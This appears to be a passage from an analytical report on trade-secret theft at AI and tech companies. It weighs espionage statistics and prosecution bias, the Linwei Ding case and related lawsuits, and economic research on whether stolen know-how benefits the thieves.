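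Better annual figures may now exist, but the public may never see them. A law reproduced by Congress.wiki requires the FBI to tell several congressional committees each year how many Chinese counterintelligence cases it has open and how many it opened. The first report was due within 30 days of 18 December 2025. Because the law covers counterintelligence cases, the figures would not normally include thefts for private competitors.

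Prosecutors' capacity also affects which thefts become public. The Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023* describes a network of more than 270 prosecutors specially trained in computer crime and intellectual property. The department treats trade-secret theft as a priority within intellectual-property crime, but only 25 of the 94 federal prosecutors' offices have a full unit of these specialists. Four of those units are in California, including one in San Jose. A theft from a Californian AI company is therefore more likely to lead to charges than a similar theft in a district with one coordinator, provided the company reports it.

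### The CSIS list

CSIS counts 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, or nine to ten a year. Where it could identify the actor and intent, 54 per cent of incidents targeted commercial technology and 29 per cent targeted military technology. Hacking was involved in 46 per cent.

In 2022, the FBI was opening new cases at more than 70 times the average rate at which CSIS adds incidents. The gap could mean that many real operations never become public, or that most investigations find no theft. These two numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

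CSIS writes that its list is probably incomplete and underestimates the problem. The list leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual-property lawsuits by American companies against Chinese entities, as well as espionage against American firms in China. One entry can also cover many victims. The entry on a Chinese military hacking unit, which security researchers exposed in 2013, covers 115 American victims since 2006. Another covers an attack on Google and more than 30 other companies, which Google announced in January 2010.

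In other ways the list is too broad. It includes a technical director at the paint company Valspar who downloaded secrets before taking a job as a vice-president at Nippon Paint in Shanghai. That looks more like an employee taking files to a competitor than espionage for the Chinese state. If the engineers who left xAI had joined a company in Shanghai instead of OpenAI, they might have appeared on such a list too.

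Changes over time are hard to interpret. CSIS found that 69 per cent of the incidents came to light after Xi Jinping took power, but it accepts that the increase after 2009 could reflect more espionage, more press attention or a government more willing to blame China. The number of listed incidents also fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial spying, then rose again within a year. The agreement may have briefly reduced hacking, or hackers may have been more careful to avoid being caught.

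### Who gets prosecuted

Most of the public evidence about state-backed theft comes from prosecutions, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. The Department of Justice (2020) stated that about 80 per cent of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of all trade-secret theft cases had at least some connection to China.

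These percentages may reflect where investigators look as well as who steals. If two groups of equal size steal equally often, but investigators catch 30 per cent of the thieves in one and 10 per cent in the other, the first group will make up 75 per cent of the defendants. Investigators who use that result to decide where to look next will keep finding more thieves in the first group, as they expect.

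Judge Vince Chhabria raised the same concern when he said he suspected that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country (Eslinger, 2025, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*). He made no finding on this, and he later upheld the theft convictions. The prosecution could have been selective even if the theft was real.

The cases at technology companies show a similar division. Wang and Xiaolang Zhang left Apple for companies with Chinese owners, Ding was building a business in China, and the three people accused over Google's phone processor are Iranian. In the main civil suits over departing employees, the new employer was American. The FBI's investigation of Li is an exception, since he was moving between American companies, but no charge against him had become public by June 2026. This pattern could be because prosecutors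 care more about theft that helps a foreign rival, which would be a reasonable priority. Either way, the defendants' nationalities are weak evidence of who steals most often.

The China Initiative also shows that announced prosecutions are a poor way to count thefts. The Justice Department started this programme in 2018 to counter Chinese national-security threats, including economic espionage. The Wire China describes its cases against American academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures, and rights groups criticised the programme. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The failed cases don't show that theft from companies was rare, since many of them were about scientists' links to China.

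In July 2026 the US government permanently dropped its economic-espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The charges concerned an alleged attempt to steal a chemical process from DuPont, which CSIS counts among its 224 incidents. The dismissal doesn't prove that no theft took place, but a count of convictions would now have to leave Pangang out.

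The US government says it focuses on China because the Chinese state solicits this kind of theft. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* describes state talent programmes that reward people for bringing foreign research and know-how to China. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, traces the best known of these, the Thousand Talents Program, to 2008 and argues that economic espionage was a significant part of it. It cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 of the programme's recruits worked for American companies, and names employees of General Electric and Coca-Cola who tried to steal secrets for Chinese entities.

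This is a good reason to expect more theft for China than for most other countries. If a government pays for know-how, more people will try to supply it. But joining a talent programme is not theft, and the figure of 600 doesn't show how many recruits stole anything. Ding's case fits the argument badly, because he applied to a talent programme months after his main uploads had ended.

Prosecutors' reading of the law also affects the statistics. In March 2025 they told the court that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have assigned the theft. They planned to rely partly on Ding's statements that his company's success would help China catch up in computing power, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer must face indictment for AI trade secret theft* (2025). Start-up founders often tell investors and officials that their business will help the country. If such statements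 are enough, prosecutors can charge many thefts for private Chinese companies as espionage, while the same theft for an American company remains ordinary theft. The share of espionage cases that involve China would then rise even if behaviour had not changed. Chhabria acquitted Ding on the espionage counts, which makes that approach harder, but the government is appealing.

### How common do insiders and experts think theft is?

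In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he was sure that people were trying to steal American AI companies' secrets, and that "they may be succeeding" (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He gave no examples of attempted or successful thefts. He was also asking for more government help in defending companies such as his own, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

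His claim that there are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" is more persuasive. Ding copied about 14,000 pages and escaped notice for 19 months. Someone who wants only a few lines can photograph or memorise them, and monitoring of file transfers will not record it. If the most valuable secrets are also the shortest, owners probably detect thefts of them less often than thefts of whole code bases. The cases that reach court, which mostly involve hundreds or thousands of files, would then be a misleading sample.

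Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's weak security is only indirect evidence of undiscovered thefts. Weak security makes thefts more likely to happen and to go unnoticed, but his account of the memo includes no estimate of either. Wray's figures and the numbers in the CSIS list cover espionage across the whole economy and government, not just AI companies.

The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, offers the closest thing to a numerical case on the other side. It calculated that in an average year between 1990 and 2019, the authorities identified about one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents as having committed espionage or a related crime, compared with about one in 13.1 million native-born Americans. The government was the victim in 83 per cent of cases, and many of the offences were breaches of arms-export rules or sanctions, so theft from companies made up only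 a small share of the cases.

Cato's figures count only people whom the authorities identified, so, like every other count, they miss undiscovered offenders. If only one offender in 50 was identified, as in the example of 500 thefts above, the rate for foreign-born residents would be about 1 in 44,000 a year. A company with 5,000 foreign-born employees would then expect one offender about every nine years. The rate is probably higher at a leading AI company, because its staff hold secrets that rivals and governments badly want, while Cato's average includes children and retired people. At 1 in 44,000, an employer who suspected someone merely for being born abroad would still nearly always be wrong.

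Theft can be a serious problem for a company even if few employees steal, because one employee with broad access can take a great deal, as Ding did.

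## Has stolen know-how helped those who took it?

There is little public evidence that stolen AI secrets helped anyone build anything. Linwei Ding attracted a seed investment, but the judge found that he never turned Google's documents into a product. Valeo came closest to proving that another company benefited, but it settled with Nvidia before a jury could decide. Research outside AI suggests that stolen know-how can be very useful to people whose skills are already close to the victim's, and much less useful to anyone else.

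### What became of Ding's company

Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee when Ding presented it in Beijing in November 2023. His slides named customers it was signing contracts or cooperating with, including a Chongqing industrial park and the company BaishanCloud. The FBI took Ding's passport six weeks after the presentation. None of the customers is known to have received a working cluster management system.

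Ding received seed capital from the incubator MiraclePlus, the State Department says, according to ABC News. MiraclePlus normally invests $300,000 for a seven per cent stake, The Wire China reported, and those terms would value Zhisuan at about $4.3 million. But much of what Ding offered investors was his own reputation, which he could have promoted without copying any files. MiraclePlus's write-up of the event described him as one of ten people in the world who could build such a platform, and claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were using the one he had built at Google.

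The demonstration video he sent MiraclePlus is a better example of use. According to logs, an executive there watched it three days after he uploaded it. If prosecutors were right that it showed Google's technology, Google's work helped him win his place in the programme. But the video was separate from the 105 documents at the centre of the trial, so it isn't evidence that he used them.

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding opened the documents after uploading them to his personal account, which fits the defence's claim that he never used them. Bloomberg Government reported the prosecution's claim that the documents would let him skip much of the design of a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars. The lack of evidence doesn't contradict that claim, which was about what the documents made possible, not what Ding did with them.

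Judge Vince Chhabria later found that Ding had not used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his start-up going. Ding's lawyers cited this finding when they asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. Chhabria still sentenced him to almost a year in prison and ordered restitution.

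Ding's fundraising in April 2023 supports the judge's view. By then he had uploaded most of the 1,255 documents, but Sinovation Ventures turned him down because his pitch left too many technical points unexplained. Either he wasn't drawing on the documents or they didn't help him explain how he would build the system.

The FBI may have stopped Ding before he could benefit from the secrets. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023 and had a one-way ticket to Beijing, so he may have meant to use them there. But he had already had some of them for 19 months, and his obstacles in that time were a lack of money, staff and chips.

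The State Department said Zhisuan had engaged in "or benefitted from" the theft, without saying which, so the department's sanctions don't show whether the theft helped the company.

### Evidence of use in the other cases

| Case | Sign that someone used the material | What a court has decided about use |
|---|---|---|
| Weibao Wang | Most of Apple's files were last opened after he left | Nothing; he left the country |
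| Valeo v. Nvidia | Valeo's code on an Nvidia engineer's screen, matching functions, rapid progress | Enough evidence for a jury; settled before trial |
| xAI v. OpenAI | xAI alleged no facts showing use by OpenAI | Claim dismissed before discovery |
| Palantir v. Jain | None at Percepta | Judge saw no evidence that Percepta had the material |
| Scale AI v. Mercor | Scale says Mercor received documents; Mercor says it never opened them | Nothing yet |
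| Apple v. OpenAI | A laptop that Apple says a former employee used to open its files for OpenAI | Nothing yet; trial due in July 2027 |

No court in these cases has found that a leading AI developer used stolen secrets, and none has heard the full evidence and found that a developer didn't. The disputes ended too early or have not reached trial, so the lack of a finding provides almost no information about how often companies use stolen material. A company that had used it would have a strong reason to settle, but so would an innocent one that wanted to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The record doesn't support a confident claim that any particular developer built its models on a rival's secrets.

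For outside intrusions, such as the 2023 breach at OpenAI, there is even less to go on.

Sarah Tishler, writing for Beck Reed Riden, lists some signs of use that a trade secret's owner can look for from outside a rival company. One is the sudden release of a competing product by a company with no experience in the field. Courts have let suits proceed in such cases, including one over a compact hose. Another sign is a patent application on closely related technology soon after the alleged theft.

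These signs are more useful for spotting theft by a newcomer than by an established developer. OpenAI has never sold a consumer device, so a first product with distinctive features of Apple's unreleased designs would be suspicious, but a better version of ChatGPT would not. Patents are also a poor guide to stolen training methods, because a company can keep the methods secret instead of patenting them.

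### Why stolen documents may not be enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) is the best-known argument that stealing designs for advanced technology does not let a country catch up. Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a leading military power. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to upgrade its fighter jets to rival those of the United States, even though globalisation and modern communications should have made copying easier.

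The two researchers attribute this to the complexity of modern weapons. A modern weapon has so many interacting parts that, as they wrote in War on the Rocks, extremely minor mistakes can make the whole system fail. Engineers find and correct such mistakes through years of testing. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to write down. A thief who copies the drawings doesn't get that skill, or the specialised suppliers and factories.

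According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, weapons production has also changed, enough to outweigh the help imitators get from easier communication. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the researchers applied the argument to reverse engineering as well as industrial espionage.

Three of the seven categories of secrets in Ding's case concerned Google's own TPU, but the plan that he and his partner Yuan Ye drew up in February 2023 called for Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips. The documents on GPU systems were more relevant, but they described machines that Ding could not easily buy, because the United States had restricted exports of both chips to China in 2022.

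The argument has limits when applied to AI. Gilli and Gilli ask whether an imitator can match the leader, but a company can profit from stolen secrets without catching up. It might avoid a failed training run or release a product three months earlier. Software is also easier to copy than an aircraft. A stolen program is identical to the original, and an engineer can often run it and see within minutes whether it works.

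### What East Germany gained from spying

The strongest evidence that industrial espionage benefits those who do it comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied what East Germany gained from the information its informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. Few such studies are possible because spy agencies rarely leave usable records, but the researchers had data on the entire flow of information from these informants, according to an earlier version of the paper (Meyersson and Glitz, 2017).

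They linked this information to differences in total factor productivity (TFP) between the two countries, sector by sector. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In a common textbook form it is

TFP = *Y* / (*K*^α × *L*^(1−α))

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the weight given to capital. If a sector's TFP rises, it is producing more from the same workers and machines, as one would expect after it acquires better technology.

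East German espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without it, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany was half as productive as West Germany, it would have been about 43 per cent as productive without the spying.

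In the 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson put the effect at 6.3 percentage points. The later figure is in different units, as a 13.3 per cent fall in the ratio. In the illustration above, that fall is 6.7 percentage points, so the two estimates may be close.

A government may send spies into sectors where it is also investing heavily, so investment could account for some of the gain found by comparing sectors. But the gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. That pattern is easier to explain if the information itself mattered, since there is no obvious reason for investment to follow the quality of an informant's reports.

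The gains were also particularly large in sectors that were already closer to West Germany's level. This partly reconciles the study with Gilli and Gilli, because engineers need the right background to make much use of a stolen design. East Germany narrowed the gap over two decades but did not close it, which is consistent with both studies.

East Germany's experience is a poor guide to what one engineer can achieve. The state ran a network of informants for 20 years and could pass what they learned to the factories it owned. Western export controls also kept East German companies from buying much of the technology legally, which made stolen information more valuable. A Chinese AI company that can't buy the best chips is in a somewhat similar position, whereas an American developer can buy those chips and hire its rivals' engineers.

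### Which AI secrets would help most?

The answer depends on how much a thief needs besides the secret itself.

A start-up with three employees could do little with a short training insight, such as a better way to order the data or a setting that stops large runs from failing, but a recipient that already trains large models would need almost nothing else to use it. Its researchers would understand the insight at once and have the chips to try it. The East German results fit this case best, because a few good pieces of information produced most of the gains and the most advanced sectors benefited most.

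Such an insight may not stay exclusive for long, because rivals can discover it themselves or hire someone who knows it. The head start that a thief gains can be written as

*G* = *T* − *s* − *a*

Here *T* is the number of months the insight would have stayed exclusive without the theft, *s* is its age when stolen and *a* is the time the recipient needs to put it to use. If an insight would stay exclusive for a year and is stolen after three months, a rival that needs two months to apply it gains seven months. If the insight would spread lawfully after six months and the rival needs four months to apply it, a theft at three months gains the rival nothing. The court papers don't give *T* for any of the stolen secrets, so they can't show how much time a thief saved.

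How much a stolen code base helps depends on what the recipient already has. xAI wrote its code for its own machines and data, and a company with a mature code base, such as OpenAI, would have trouble merging xAI's code into its own. Its engineers could still read the code for ideas and exact settings. A newcomer with enough chips might gain more by running the code directly. No jury tested Valeo's evidence against Nvidia, but it suggests that stolen code can help even a large and capable company.

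Chip designs fit Gilli and Gilli's argument best. To use one, a recipient needs a design team, a factory able to make the chip and software to run on it, each of which can take years to arrange. A designer at a competing chip company might still learn from Google's specifications which approaches work, without copying the whole chip.

Neither study applies well to model weights, because weights are a finished product rather than instructions for making one. Outsiders already run the weights that developers such as Mistral publish, so a thief with enough chips and ordinary engineering skill could run stolen weights without knowing how the model was trained. The thief would benefit only to the extent that the stolen model was better than the best free one, and that advantage would shrink as better free models came out. Improving the stolen model or training its successor would require tacit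 knowledge that the weights lack.

Unreleased weights would be the easiest kind of secret to use, but the main cases offer the least evidence about them because none includes a confirmed theft of such weights.

### What a lawful hire brings

The benefit of a theft is what the new employer gained beyond what it would have learned anyway by hiring the same person. Hiring alone could account for most of the gain, because an experienced engineer brings skill and judgement and, unlike a document, can answer questions and notice mistakes.

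An engineer's lawful move can also lead to a similar chip elsewhere. Yanggong Yifan worked on several generations of Google's TPU before developing a similar chip in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese startup founded by Google engineer claims to have developed its own*. His startup says it owns the core design and relies on no foreign technology licences. It claims the chip is 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

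Yanggong founded Zhonghao Xinying in 2018. TrendForce reports that the company has reached mass production using an older 12-nanometre manufacturing process and sells a cluster of 1,024 of its processors. Yanggong is not accused in any of the theft cases described here.

Ding had some 14,000 pages from Google but built nothing. Yanggong, who had experience of designing the chip, did build one. This suggests that experience is more useful than documents, but the evidence is only one pair of companies. Yanggong has had years to develop the chip, while the FBI searched Ding's home about three months after he incorporated Zhisuan. Ding was also planning to sell software, not chips.

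Engineers' pay suggests the same, because companies would have less reason to offer people such as Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture millions of dollars if a rival's files could replace the people who wrote them. But some of that money is for future work, so it doesn't measure the value of what the engineers already know.

Stolen files can still add to what a hire knows. They preserve exact numbers that people forget, and they can cover parts of a system that the engineer never worked on, as many of Ding's did. They are probably most useful to someone with the experience to interpret them, such as an engineer moving to a direct competitor that has the staff and chips to act on them. But any benefit is also hardest to detect in that case, because the new employer could have made the same progress through the engineer's lawful knowledge alone.
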